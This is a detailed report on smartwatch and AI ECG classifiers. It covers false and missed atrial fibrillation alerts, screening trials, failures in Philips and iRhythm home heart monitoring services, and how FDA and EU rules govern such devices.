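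The study is better evidence of how much work a watch reading can create than of the watch's accuracy. Some of the other 89% may have had correct readings, because atrial fibrillation was already known in 58 of the 264 patients and a correct reading in one of them would not count as a new diagnosis. Doctors also chose the tests individually and may have missed episodes that had ended. However, two-thirds of the patients had symptoms such as palpitations, which would have justified some of the tests without a watch.

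Those 58 patients should not have been using the alert feature, because Apple intends it for people without a diagnosis. Another 23 patients were under 22, the minimum age for using it. Wyatt and colleagues recommend stricter controls on who can turn it on.

Alerts can also cause worry. In the Michigan study, 32 of the 76 people assessed (42%) reported anxiety about their alarms, which was mild in 26 and moderate in six. Most of those alarms came from blood pressure monitors, so the figure may not apply to watches. *False Atrial Fibrillation Alerts from Smartwatches* did study watches, and it is the source of the link between false alerts and poorer well-being mentioned in the first section. Its participants had all survived a stroke, so an alert may have frightened them more than it would a healthy 30-year-old. The sample was also modest and the follow-up short.

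People who already have atrial fibrillation may get more care if they use a wearable device. *Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* compared users with similar non-users among 16,320 patients. After 90 days, average pulse rates were similar, but the users had received more care, particularly ablation, a procedure that destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop the abnormal rhythm. This doesn't prove that the devices caused the extra procedures, because people who buy a watch to monitor their heart may also be keener on treatment. Pulse rate is also a poor measure of whether an ablation helped.

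### When the watch gives no warning

The absence of an alert is weak evidence of a normal rhythm. During the week when participants in the Fitbit study wore an ECG patch, the software detected atrial fibrillation in about 68% of the people who had it. The software had a median of eight hours of usable pulse data a day, mostly from sleep, and 22% of the people with atrial fibrillation had it only while awake.

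The Apple study's final survey also suggests that many people with atrial fibrillation received no alert. MedTech Dive reports that 404 of the 929 alerted people who answered had since received a diagnosis of the condition, as had 3,070 of the 293,015 people who had received no alert. The unalerted group accounted for 88% of the new diagnoses, although only 1% of that group had one. The survey can't be used to calculate the watch's sensitivity, because it relied on people's own reports and some may have developed the condition after the monitoring ended.

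A normal result is more dangerous when the wearer has a problem that the watch doesn't check for. During a heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, but the heartbeat can stay regular, so the watch may correctly report sinus rhythm while the muscle is dying. Doctors look for a heart attack using blood tests and the shape of the waves on a twelve-lead ECG, and the rhythm software assesses neither. Thirty-two of the Mayo patients complained of chest pain. Someone with new chest pain needs emergency care whatever the watch shows.

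### Does finding more atrial fibrillation prevent strokes?

Blood thinners prevent many strokes in people diagnosed with atrial fibrillation in ordinary care. Screening finds a different group, who have shorter episodes and often no symptoms. Lubitz and colleagues cite evidence that stroke risk depends on how long episodes last and what share of the time a person spends in atrial fibrillation. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation from Sinus-Rhythm Electrocardiograms* (Pantelidis, Vythoulkas-Biotis and colleagues, 2026) calls the value of treating such hidden cases debatable.

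Randomised trials of screening have found more atrial fibrillation without showing a clear fall in strokes. In the Danish LOOP trial (Svendsen et al., 2021), doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation in 32% of people aged 70 to 90 who received a monitor under the skin, compared with 12% of those under usual care. Strokes and similar blockages were about 20% less common in the monitored group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

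The Swedish STROKESTOP trial (Svennberg and colleagues, 2021) invited people aged 75 and 76 to record ECGs at home for two weeks. Strokes, serious bleeds and deaths combined were 4% less common in the invited group, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The British AMALFI trial (Wijesurendra and colleagues, 2025) posted an ECG patch to one group of older people at raised risk of stroke. After two and a half years, 6.8% of that group had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, compared with 5.4% of the control group, but the two groups had similar numbers of strokes. Neither trial used a watch, and their participants were much older than typical watch owners, whose median age in the Fitbit study was 47.

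Using AI to choose whom to screen can further raise the number of diagnoses. Pantelidis and colleagues describe a study in which a neural network read normal-rhythm ECGs and picked out people likely to have hidden atrial fibrillation. A patch worn for up to 30 days detected atrial fibrillation in 7.6% of the high-risk group and 1.6% of the low-risk group. The study wasn't randomised and didn't measure strokes.

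Treatment can also cause bleeding. In the ARTESiA trial (Healey and colleagues, 2023), patients whose pacemakers or other implants had recorded short episodes of atrial fibrillation took either the blood thinner apixaban or aspirin. Compared with aspirin, apixaban prevented about five strokes or similar blockages and caused about eight additional major bleeds for every 1,000 patients treated for a year. The average participant was 77. A healthy 45-year-old has a much lower risk of stroke and so would benefit less from the drug.

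In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening people aged 50 and over without symptoms. But in its 2024 guidelines, the European Society of Cardiology advised doctors to check the heart rhythm of everyone aged 65 and over at medical visits. It also advised them to consider longer ECG screening from the age of 75, or from 65 in people with other risk factors for stroke.

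### Cost depends on false alarms

The case for watch screening rests largely on computer models. Chen, Khurshid and colleagues (2022) built the simulation of people aged 65 and over described in the first section. Their preferred strategy used the light sensor first, then a watch ECG, and then a patch to confirm the result. It cost about $58,000 for each additional year of healthy life, which American analysts usually consider acceptable. The researchers had to assume that treating these cases prevents strokes, which the screening trials have not clearly shown.

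Each extra step removes false alarms before they lead to expensive care. The next table shows how many alarms a clinic would have to investigate to find one true case in each of the two age groups from the earlier table, with sensitivity kept at 86%.

| Specificity | Under 40 | Over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 257 | 9.3 |
| 94% | 71 | 3.3 |
| 99% | 13 | 1.4 |

If each investigation cost $300, finding a case in the older group would cost about $1,000 at 94% specificity. In the younger group, it would cost about $21,000, and most of the people found would gain little from blood thinners.

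A watch owner can also repeat the test as often as they like. If errors were independent, a healthy person who recorded one ECG a month would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even at 99% specificity (1 − 0.99¹²), and a 52% chance at 94%. Errors probably recur in the same people, such as those with frequent extra beats, so fewer people would get a false alarm but some would get several.

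## Missed alerts in prescribed home heart monitors

Doctors prescribe home heart monitors to find out whether an abnormal rhythm is causing symptoms such as fainting or palpitations. This isn't screening, and serious rhythm disorders are more common in these patients than among watch owners. Staff check the monitor's alerts and contact the doctor, whereas watch owners have to decide for themselves whether to see a doctor after an alert. Two American cases show that a doctor may still never hear about an abnormality the software has detected.

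### From the patient's chest to the doctor

A typical service has five steps:

1. The patient wears a patch or a set of electrodes that records the ECG day and night, often for a week or two.
2. Software searches the recording for abnormal rhythms. Patients can also trigger a recording themselves when they feel symptoms.
3. The device sends these events to a monitoring centre over a mobile phone network.
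4. A technician at the centre reviews them.
5. The centre notifies the doctor promptly about events that meet agreed criteria. The rest go into a report.

The order varies, since some systems analyse the recording again after it reaches the centre. An abnormal rhythm has to get through every step before the doctor can act on it:

share of episodes that reach the doctor = share detected × share transmitted × share passed to a technician × share the technician recognises × share the doctor is told about

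Each share counts only episodes that got through the previous step. Suppose the software detects 95% of episodes, the device transmits 99% of those, and the last two steps each work 98% of the time. If the centre's system passes every event to a technician, roughly 90% of episodes reach the doctor. If it passes on only 90% of events, roughly 81% do. The software's published sensitivity would be 95% in both cases.

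### The disabled step in Philips's software

Philips sells the Mobile Cardiac Outpatient Telemetry service in the United States. Its subsidiary Braemar makes the Monitoring Service Application, the software that processes the incoming ECGs. According to the FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, this software failed to route some events correctly between July 2022 and July 2024, so no technician reviewed them.

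The events included episodes that an algorithm had already identified as:

- atrial fibrillation
- a pause in the heartbeat
- supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles
- ventricular tachycardia, a fast and often dangerous rhythm that starts in the ventricles
- second- or third-degree AV block, in which some or all of the atria's impulses fail to reach the ventricles

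Some of these events met the criteria for notifying the doctor, but the doctor received no notice. Other events may have been missing from the reports. A doctor who read an incomplete report could reasonably have concluded that the patient's fainting was unrelated to the heart.

The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Monitoring Service Application (MSA)* (2024) traces the fault to a step called "Secondary Analysis", which was switched off. The FDA lists the cause as "use error", though it can revise this until the recall ends. Philips calls it a software configuration issue. Both descriptions suggest that the software had the wrong setting, not that the algorithm was bad at recognising abnormal rhythms.

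The failure therefore came after detection and before the technician's review. Testing the detection algorithm alone, even on thousands of labelled ECGs, would have missed it, because the algorithm could have been highly accurate while the live service was dropping events. To find the fault, someone would have had to send a recording with a known abnormality through the whole service and check that it appeared on a technician's screen. Comparing the number of events received and reviewed each day might also have exposed it within days.

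Philips (2025) says it found the problem itself by acting fast on "post market surveillance signals" (information gathered after a product goes on sale). In its statement, the company doesn't explain what those signals were or why the fault lasted two years. Philips wrote to customers on 18 December 2024, about five months after the end of the affected period. By then, a patient monitored in July 2022 had gone more than two years without a corrected report.

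The recall record lists 41,282 customers and a quantity of about 130,000. Because only one copy of the software was in use, the larger figure is probably the number of patients or prescriptions. Neither the FDA nor Philips says what share of events the system failed to route.

### Correcting old reports

The FDA put the recall in its most serious class, but nobody had to return a device or install an update. Philips says the service is working normally again. The correction is to reanalyse old recordings, but only if the doctor asks. Doctors can log in to a website, see which patients were affected and request a new analysis for any or all of them. Philips then posts a report of what has changed, or a notice that nothing has.

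If the new analysis finds an event that should have been urgent, the event appears in that report, but Philips doesn't alert the practice through its usual channels. A patient who had atrial fibrillation in 2023 may need a blood thinner now, and one with an AV block may need a pacemaker. A doctor who ignores the letter or chooses "none" won't learn of either problem.

Under the FDA notice, doctors, not Philips, tell patients about the recall, so a patient who has changed medical practices since the recording could easily never hear about it. The FDA's database still listed the recall as open in April 2026.

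### The transmission limit on iRhythm's monitor

The Zio AT, from the Californian company iRhythm, is a patch that records continuously for up to 14 days, according to MedTech Dive. It transmits events during that time, and the company reports on the whole recording afterwards. The FDA inspected iRhythm in the summer of 2022 and sent it a warning letter in May 2023 (*iRhythm Technologies, Inc*, 2023).

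The main safety problem in the letter was that the device could transmit at most 500 automatically detected events and 100 triggered by the patient. After that, it kept recording but stopped transmitting. Over 14 days, the limits allow about 36 automatic events and seven patient-triggered ones a day. If the software detected 100 events a day, the device would reach its limit on the fifth day, and the doctor would learn nothing about the next nine days until the final report.

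The limit mainly affects patients whose software detects many events. Some have frequent abnormal rhythms and need monitoring the most. Others may just have noisy recordings, since false detections presumably count towards the limit too. A more sensitive algorithm could make this worse, because the extra false alarms would make patients reach the limit sooner.

This failure was in transmission, the third step. Testing the algorithm on stored ECGs would not have revealed it, because such a test does not limit how many events the algorithm can report. To find it, testers would have needed to run the device for a full 14 days with a patient, or a simulated signal, that produced hundreds of events.

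Doctors couldn't plan for the limit because the instructions didn't mention it. A small alert appeared on reports when a device was near or at the limit, with no explanation of what it meant or what to do. Patients received no information about the limit.

iRhythm's marketing made the limit more dangerous. The FDA had cleared the device for long-term monitoring of patients who weren't critically ill and didn't need real-time monitoring, but the company advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients" and said that notices could arrive "immediately". Waiting for the final report may be acceptable for someone with occasional palpitations, but a patient at risk of a life-threatening rhythm may need treatment the same day.

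### Locked recordings and a changed algorithm

The FDA found another fault between transmission and review. If a patient's registration was incomplete, the system collected the ECG but nobody could read it. iRhythm had known of this since at least 2017. The investigators confirmed 39 examples, and the inaccessible data included atrial fibrillation and an abnormally slow heartbeat that required a notice to the doctor. iRhythm replied that it needed the registration details to meet rules linked to Medicare billing, which doesn't explain why a patient could wear a monitor that no one was reading. Testing the algorithm wouldn't have exposed this fault either.

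One of the FDA's objections did concern detection. In September 2019 iRhythm adjusted an algorithm in the device without seeking new clearance, and judged that the change wouldn't significantly affect any clinical outcome. The FDA replied that such a change could cause missed or incorrect detections, and that the company needed data from patients to show that performance hadn't declined. The FDA didn't say that accuracy had fallen, and a test of the algorithm would have settled whether it had.

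### The company's reply and the outcome so far

The FDA wrote that iRhythm had received complaints about the transmission limit since at least 2019. Devices were supposed to reach the limit only rarely, but the complaints showed that they reached it more often than expected. iRhythm maintained that the limit was part of the design, not a defect. It said it notified doctors when a device approached the limit and offered a replacement patch. If it couldn't reach the doctor, it proposed to send a new device straight to the patient. The FDA called this inadequate because the patient would still not know about the limit or what to do with the second device.

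iRhythm also offered to drop "high-risk" from its marketing and to change "near real-time monitoring" to "near real time cardiac event monitoring". The FDA rejected the new wording, since it still implied timely warnings of life-threatening rhythms.

According to iRhythm's annual report of February 2026, the company sent customers a notice in September 2022 about the transmission limit and the need to complete registration, which the FDA classified as a recall of middle severity. In March 2023 the company asked the FDA to close the recall, but it was still open three years later. Inspections in July 2024 raised new concerns, including how the company handled complaints and assessed the risks of technicians' work on ECG reports. In October 2024 the FDA cleared the earlier design changes and, nine days later, further modifications and new labelling.

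MarketBeat's *iRhythm Technologies Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026) reports that iRhythm was still under the warning letter in April 2026, almost three years after receiving it. iRhythm's chief executive said that an independent review of its quality system had found nothing material. The device has stayed on the market throughout.

The legal consequences are also unresolved. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice demanded documents about the Zio AT and iRhythm's reimbursement claims, according to the company's disclosures in *Commitments and Contingencies*. Investors sued the company over its statements to them about the device, including its data transmission, and the *Notice of (I) Pendency of Class Action and Proposed Settlement* sets out a proposed settlement. Neither a demand for documents nor a settlement establishes that the device harmed anyone.

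### Reported harm and proven harm

The FDA knows of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the Philips fault. Its letter to iRhythm also mentions two deaths among the complaints about the transmission limit. The FDA hasn't said that the faults caused these injuries or deaths.

Manufacturers must report a death or serious injury within 30 days if they have information that "reasonably suggests" their device may have caused or contributed to it. This standard is deliberately low so that regulators hear about problems early. Proving that a missed alert caused a death is much harder, because investigators would have to show that the recording contained an abnormal rhythm, that the doctor would have acted on a notice in time, and that treatment would have prevented the death.

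iRhythm points out that its patients often have several illnesses, and that someone may die while wearing a monitor that could not have prevented the death. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, but it is correct. People with suspected heart rhythm problems have a higher risk of dying than others, whether or not their monitor works.

The number of reports can also be too low. If a monitor detects atrial fibrillation but the notice never arrives, and the patient then has a stroke caused by the atrial fibrillation, neither the patient nor the doctor would have reason to blame the monitor. Dividing 109 injuries by 130,000, which gives about one in 1,200, is not a reliable way to estimate the risk.

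Whether the FDA receives a report also depends on how the company classifies the complaint. iRhythm learned of two deaths of Zio AT patients on 25 October 2021, but the FDA received the reports 11 and 13 months later, after its inspection. The company then went back through 999,328 complaints and submitted 13 reports. The FDA identified two more complaints that iRhythm should have reported. The company had classified both as malfunctions it didn't need to report, although in each case the device had reached its limit before a significant abnormal rhythm occurred.

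The Philips recordings could provide better evidence, because the company can still reanalyse them. Researchers could check whether each injured patient had an unreviewed event before the injury, and whether doctors would normally have treated that kind of event. The FDA's notices have not included such an analysis.

### Who reads a recording that nobody ordered?

With a prescribed monitor, it is at least clear who should act. In November 2023 the FDA created a product category called "Outpatient Cardiac Telemetry" and placed the Zio AT in it. The category's definition, as quoted by iRhythm, includes a round-the-clock analysis centre, review by a qualified person and transmission to the prescribing doctor. iRhythm warns investors that regulators could therefore treat its monitoring centre's work as part of the device. That would be sensible, since both companies' most serious faults lay outside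 the detection algorithm.

Recordings that patients start themselves have no such arrangement. In an October 2026 review, El-Medany and colleagues found that responsibility for reading and acting on them remains poorly defined. Most of the prospective and real-world studies don't specify whether a general practitioner, a cardiologist or a remote monitoring service should interpret the results, or how often to check them.

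Many watches also export recordings as PDFs, which patients email or upload by hand and which may never enter the medical record. A patient who emails a tracing on Friday evening may assume that a doctor has seen it, while the practice may not know it exists. El-Medany and colleagues list possible solutions, such as central telehealth services or nurses who sort incoming recordings, but nobody has tested these in prospective studies.

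A clinic that accepts such recordings could tell patients who reads them, how soon, and what to do if they feel ill in the meantime. If a clinic can't read them promptly, it would be better to refuse them openly than to let them collect in an inbox.

### Too many alerts

Implanted monitors give some idea of the workload that continuous recording can create. An implantable loop recorder is a small device under the skin that records the heart's rhythm and sends events to a clinic. El-Medany and colleagues report that these recorders produce a disproportionate share of transmissions from implanted heart devices, although only a minority of patients with such devices have one. False alerts are common. Extra beats can look like atrial fibrillation, and a brief loss of signal can look like a pause in the heartbeat.

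Doctors selected these patients, and a clinic expects their data. Watch owners could send far more recordings to practices with no staff assigned to read them.

Clinics that follow implanted devices have reduced their workload by filtering and ranking alerts before clinicians see them, and by agreeing in advance how to respond to each type. For handheld and portable ECGs, El-Medany and colleagues cite neural networks that screen out poor recordings and reduce false atrial fibrillation alerts by about 22% to 25%. iRhythm is seeking clearance for an AI algorithm that it says could eventually halve the time its technicians spend on review.

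Filtering saves time but adds another step at which a real event can be missed. Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 alerts a week, of which 100 are real, and each takes three minutes to read. A filter that removes a quarter of the false alerts saves about 11 hours of work a week. If it also removes 2% of the real ones, two real events a week, or about 100 a year, never reach the staff.

A clinic can measure this loss by having a technician read a random sample of the discarded alerts. Reading 50 a week would take two and a half hours, so the clinic would keep most of the time the filter saves. About one discarded alert in 100 is real in this example, so the sample would include at least one real event in about two weeks out of five. Over a year, the samples would give a rough estimate of how many real events the filter removes. They would also give early warning if a changed setting made the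 filter discard many more.

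## What regulators check before an ECG classifier is sold

In the United States, a company needs clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it can sell most ECG classifiers. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally need full approval, usually supported by clinical trials. The classifiers for weak pumping, structural heart disease and pulmonary hypertension are in class II, where a company can instead show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, a route called 510(k). The FDA had already applied class II status when it cleared Anumana's classifier for weak pumping in 2023, although Blankenship (2026), in *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*, reported the status as new in September 2026.

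### Comparison with an earlier product

A 510(k) application starts with the intended use, which states what the product detects, in which patients, from which recording and for which users. The company then names an earlier product, called the predicate. The new product must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions about safety or effectiveness. The company also submits test results, and the FDA publishes a summary after clearance.

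A new classifier's predicate can be a product that detects a different disease. Anumana's classifier for weak pumping and EchoNext, the classifier for structural heart disease, both used Viz HCM, which looks for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a rare disease in which the heart muscle becomes abnormally thick. Viz HCM itself had no predicate and reached the market through De Novo, a separate route for new kinds of device. The FDA accepted that the later products had equivalent uses because all three read a 12-lead ECG and notify a clinician that a patient may need further tests. "Substantially equivalent" therefore doesn't mean that EchoNext detects a narrowed valve as well as Viz HCM detects thickened muscle.

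The accuracy evidence can come entirely from old records. Anumana's classifier and EchoNext both met targets set before the test. The FDA summary for EchoNext calls its study "retrospective" in one place and "prospectively enrolled" in another. The patients had ECGs and scans that their doctors had ordered anyway, which fits "retrospective" better. This matters because a prospective study could have recorded what doctors did with the alerts.

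The FDA doesn't require these companies to show that patients live longer, stay out of hospital or get better treatment, or that the classifier chooses patients for scans better than doctors do. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Clears AI to Fix Wearable ECG Flaws*, likewise says that clearance of a rhythm classifier is not evidence of better survival. Companies also can't present a 510(k) clearance as official approval of the product, under a rule that the FDA cites in its clearance letters.

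### Permitted uses of three products

The table compares Anumana's classifier and EchoNext with the ECG app on the Apple Watch. The details come from the FDA's summaries, Apple's *ECG app Instructions for Use* and Innolitics' copy of the app's 2020 record.

| | Anumana, weak pumping | EchoNext, structural disease | Apple ECG app, heart rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available to | Clinicians, on prescription | Clinicians, on prescription | Anyone, without a prescription |
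| Permitted patients | Adults at risk of heart failure | Adults aged 18 and over | Adults aged 22 and over |
| Recording | 12-lead ECG from a compatible machine | 12-lead ECG from a compatible machine | One lead from an Apple Watch |
| Not for | ECGs with a paced rhythm; monitoring | Patients with implanted pacemakers | Not recommended with other known rhythm disorders |
| Main warning | A negative result shouldn't end testing in a high-risk patient | Results don't rule out further tests | Consult a professional before acting on a result |
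| Sensitivity | 84.5% | 73.7% | 98.5% |
| Specificity | 83.6% | 75.2% | 99.3% |

Atrial fibrillation is much easier to recognise on an ECG than weak pumping, so the app's higher figures don't mean it is a better classifier. The figures also come from a trial of 546 people and exclude recordings the app couldn't classify.

"At risk of heart failure" is a broad category. Anumana's examples include patients who have had a heart attack, take drugs that can damage the heart or have recently given birth, but the list is explicitly open-ended. Eko's examples for a similar product also include high blood pressure, diabetes and obesity, according to Innolitics. About four in ten American adults are obese, so a doctor could count a large part of the population as at risk.

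The patients in the accuracy study may differ greatly from those covered by the label. Patients in Anumana's study had an average age of 66, and the FDA summary reports lower sensitivity in younger patients. Anumana's label includes women who have recently given birth, who are mostly young. Two classifiers for weak pumping missed many cases in the obstetric study described earlier. EchoNext's label is even broader because it doesn't require symptoms or any risk factor. A doctor can use EchoNext on a healthy 25-year-old, although everyone in its validation study had been sent for a heart scan.

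Regulators can restrict a classifier's label to certain patients and settings. *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs* (Hodson, 2026) reports that the Tempus classifier is only for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no known pulmonary hypertension. The ECG must come from a healthcare facility. These limits make it more likely that a reasonable share of alarms will be correct.

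### PulseAI's rhythm classifier

The Belfast company PulseAI announced in November 2026 that the FDA had cleared its AI software for finding rhythm disorders in recordings from wearables (PulseAI, 2026). The software is meant to help clinicians interpret recordings, especially those a watch's own software can't classify.

Love Ballymena's *NI AI firm secures US clearance for technology to improve heart rhythm* (2026) reports the main published result, a 92% reduction in inconclusive Apple Watch readings in a study of 296 people. The watch's software fails to classify about 20% of recordings, according to the pooled studies in the section on irregular-rhythm alerts. At that rate, inconclusive results would fall from 200 to 16 per 1,000 recordings.

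Whether this saves work depends on how often the 184 new answers are right, and these recordings were the hardest for the watch to classify. If they all came from people without atrial fibrillation and the new software misclassified 10% of them as atrial fibrillation, about 18 inconclusive results would become false alarms. Love Ballymena also reports better sensitivity for atrial fibrillation, but the specificity on the previously unclassified recordings would be more useful to a clinic. Yesil's account of the clearance omits the warnings and which patients the software may be used on. A clinic would need both before using the software on recordings that patients send in.

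### Can a healthy person use these products at home?

The permitted use of the Apple Watch's rhythm features covers healthy adults aged 22 or over, who do not need a prescription.

The study behind Apple's irregular-rhythm alerts included many people with a history of atrial fibrillation, although Apple intends the alerts for people without a diagnosis. Innolitics reports that 573 people with and without such a history wore an Apple Watch and an ECG patch for up to 13 days. The main analysis used 432 of them. The watch alerted 124 of the 140 people whose patch recorded atrial fibrillation (88.6%) and two of the 292 whose patch did not (0.7%). People who already have a diagnosis may have longer episodes, which are easier to detect, so the sensitivity could be lower in people without one.

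About 98% of the people alerted in that analysis had atrial fibrillation, because nearly a third of participants had it. If 1% of a group of watch owners had atrial fibrillation during the same period, about 57% of alerts would be correct at the same error rates.

None of the clearances described here for structural disease classifiers covers this kind of use at home. Anumana's classifier and EchoNext need a 12-lead ECG, and Eko's needs a recording from its stethoscope. The studies that used smartwatch ECGs to detect weak pumping show that a watch-based product may be possible, but they don't extend an existing clearance to watches. American law generally lets doctors use a cleared device for something outside its clearance if they judge that a patient would benefit, but the company can't promote it for that use.

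A home recorder that produces a 12-lead ECG may still not be cleared for use with a classifier. HeartBeam sells a portable device that records three leads and computes a 12-lead ECG from them. Innolitics' *HeartBeam AIMIGo with 12-L ECG Synthesis Software System* lists a few rhythms that doctors may assess from this ECG, such as atrial fibrillation and an unusually slow heartbeat. It excludes thickened heart muscle, conduction disorders and heart attacks, and states that the generated ECG doesn't replace a standard one. A classifier for structural disease might accept the file and return a result, but neither product's clearance would cover it.

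### Why the recording device matters

El-Medany and colleagues explain that a regulator may evaluate a classifier together with particular hardware, because accuracy can depend on the recording device. Clearance for one combination therefore may not cover the same network used with different hardware.

Anumana's validation study shows that the ECG machine can greatly affect how many recordings a classifier rejects. Each of the four hospitals supplied 4,000 ECGs. Judging by how many Carter and colleagues could analyse, the product rejected 0.8% of those from the Boston hospital but 32% of those from Montefiore in New York. Most of the rejections across the study were due to a filter setting. It was right to reject recordings the classifier wasn't designed for, but Montefiore would have had no result for nearly a third of its patients.

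The 2023 study included three ECG machines made by GE and one made by Philips. In 2025 Anumana asked the FDA to add two more Philips models from the same series, supplying tests of the software and labelling but no new accuracy results from patients. Omitting new patient results is reasonable if the machines produce nearly identical signals, but would be much less reasonable if the classifier were moved to a watch, where Lin's team found a large loss of accuracy.

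Some products are compatible with more devices. In December 2025 the FDA cleared AccurECG, which classifies rhythm in single-lead portable recordings. Innolitics lists it as "device independent", and it accepts several common file formats. Wide compatibility is easier to justify for classifying rhythm than for detecting weak pumping, because a change of device affects rhythm classification less. A clinic should still check whether the original study included the device the clinic uses, because a file can open correctly but contain a badly filtered signal.

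### How a company can update a cleared classifier

A company normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The company first decides for itself whether a change meets that threshold, but the FDA may disagree, as it did with the algorithm that iRhythm adjusted in 2019. A predetermined change control plan avoids some of these disputes. In the plan, the company describes future changes and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan along with the product, and the company can then make those changes without applying again.

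Anumana received such a plan in 2025. For each update, the FDA summary requires the company to:

- test the new version on past records from several centres, adding at least 20% new data to the validation set
- match or exceed the previous version's measured sensitivity and specificity
- show a higher value for at least one of them, or a higher lower limit on its confidence interval
- tell users about the change and the new results

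These conditions prevent the company from accepting more missed cases in exchange for fewer false alarms, at least on the overall figures. But the lower limit of a confidence interval rises when a study includes more patients, even if the classifier is no better. With 1,096 cases and a sensitivity of 84.5%, adding 20% more cases at the same sensitivity would raise the lower limit by about 0.2 percentage points. An update could therefore count as an improvement without detecting a larger share of cases if the company compared its result with the old version's published result. Testing both versions on the enlarged dataset would avoid this.

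If developers reuse the same test data for several updates, they will know which versions did well on those records, and may choose changes that suit those records but don't help new patients. The published conditions also set no minimum performance for any patient group. Sensitivity could fall in young women and still rise overall if it improved in older men, who account for more of the cases.

EchoNext has no such plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database, so its maker would have to apply again for a significant change to the model. The last application took about four months, from 2 February to 8 June 2026. A similar wait would delay an update that fixes a fault, but it would let the FDA examine each significant change before patients are exposed to it.

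### Wellness features and decision software

Some health software, including general wellness products and clinical decision support software, doesn't need clearance. The FDA revised its guidance on both groups on 6 January 2026.

A wellness product encourages a healthy lifestyle and makes no claim to diagnose or treat a disease. The revised guidance gives companies more freedom to offer non-invasive sensors that estimate values such as blood pressure, provided the purpose is wellness and the product doesn't replace a medical device. A product may also suggest that the user see a professional when a reading is outside the range suitable for wellness use, but it must not name a disease, call the reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

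For heart features on a watch, the line falls roughly as follows:

| Feature | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Pulse during exercise, or variation in pulse as a guide to recovery | Wellness |
| General suggestion to see a professional after an unusual reading | Wellness, if it meets the conditions above |
| Alert for possible atrial fibrillation | Medical device |
| ECG score for weak pumping or a diseased valve | Medical device |

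If a company ran a disease classifier in the background and showed only a vague suggestion to see a doctor, the software probably wouldn't qualify as a wellness product, because it would still be analysing an ECG to detect disease. For features that do qualify, the FDA doesn't review accuracy before sale, and buyers have no clearance summary to consult.

The exemption for decision support comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must support a health professional, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently. It also must not analyse medical images, or patterns or signals from a system that acquires signals. An ECG is such a signal, so an ECG classifier fails this condition however clear the explanation of its result.

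The January revision relaxed the policy on software that offers a single recommendation when only one is medically appropriate. It didn't change the condition on signals, which is in the law itself. A program that finds high blood pressure and breathlessness in a patient's record, shows both to the doctor and suggests an ECG might therefore be exempt, but a network that reads the resulting ECG is not.

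### The European rules

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 26 May 2021, puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could seriously harm someone's health, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or higher before it can carry the CE mark. Some older products can stay on the market under the previous rules until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions.

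The manufacturer must show that the product's benefits outweigh its risks, and must keep collecting evidence after sale. For diagnostic software, accurate information can count as the benefit, so, as in the United States, the manufacturer doesn't normally have to prove that patients live longer.

European buyers may find it harder to check the evidence, because the regulation requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. An ECG classifier in class IIa or IIb can therefore reach clinics without an official public summary like the FDA's, unless the company chooses to publish its results.

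The EU's AI Act adds a second set of requirements. El-Medany and colleagues note that AI in a medical device can count as high-risk, depending on the device's class and how it is assessed. In practice, this covers AI devices that a notified body must assess. Their manufacturers must manage the quality of training data, keep records of the system's operation and allow for human oversight. The Act also lets them define future changes in the original assessment, much like a change control plan in the United States.

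These requirements start later than much of the Act:

- 1 August 2024: the Act entered into force.
- 2 February 2025: bans on certain uses of AI began to apply.
- 2 August 2026: most of the Act's general provisions began to apply.
- 2 August 2027: high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices, under the Act as adopted in 2024.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the last of these dates to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, a classifier sold in December 2026 doesn't have to meet the high-risk requirements, though the Medical Device Regulation applies in full to new products. Products already on the market when the requirements begin will mostly be exempt until their makers change the design significantly.

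### The case for lighter rules

Earlier access to ECG classifiers could help patients who can't easily get a heart scan. Anumana argues in its FDA application that its classifier addresses an unmet need in primary and emergency care, where ultrasound may be unavailable or hard to use. Marty Makary, the FDA commissioner who announced the January 2026 guidance, presented it as a way to remove unnecessary regulation and help new technology reach people.

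The present rules can also block useful products. El-Medany and colleagues warn that tying a classifier to its hardware may keep a good model from being used on other brands' devices. HeartBeam nearly suffered a long delay, and a small company might not survive a year without sales. Boyle (2025), in *Heartbeam wins appeal, gains FDA clearance*, reports that the FDA rejected HeartBeam's application in November 2025, then cleared the product in December after an appeal.

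Real use can also reveal problems that don't appear in old hospital records, and change control plans let a company act on what it learns. This is a good argument for updating products faster, but a less convincing one for selling them on weaker evidence, because companies learn from use only if someone collects the right data.

### The case for stricter rules

Those data are hard to collect. As with the home monitors, harm from a missed case may never be reported to the regulator, because someone who becomes ill two years after a negative result has little reason to blame the ECG. Babic, Cohen and colleagues argue in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025) that the FDA's adverse-event reporting system is inadequate for judging the safety of AI devices.

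Routine checks of negative results would help, but they are expensive. At 2% prevalence and with Anumana's published error rates, about one negative result in 260 is a missed case, so a clinic would have to scan roughly 2,600 people with negative results to find ten missed cases. Companies are unlikely to pay for that voluntarily. A regulator could require several hospitals to share the work and choose the patients at random to avoid verification bias.

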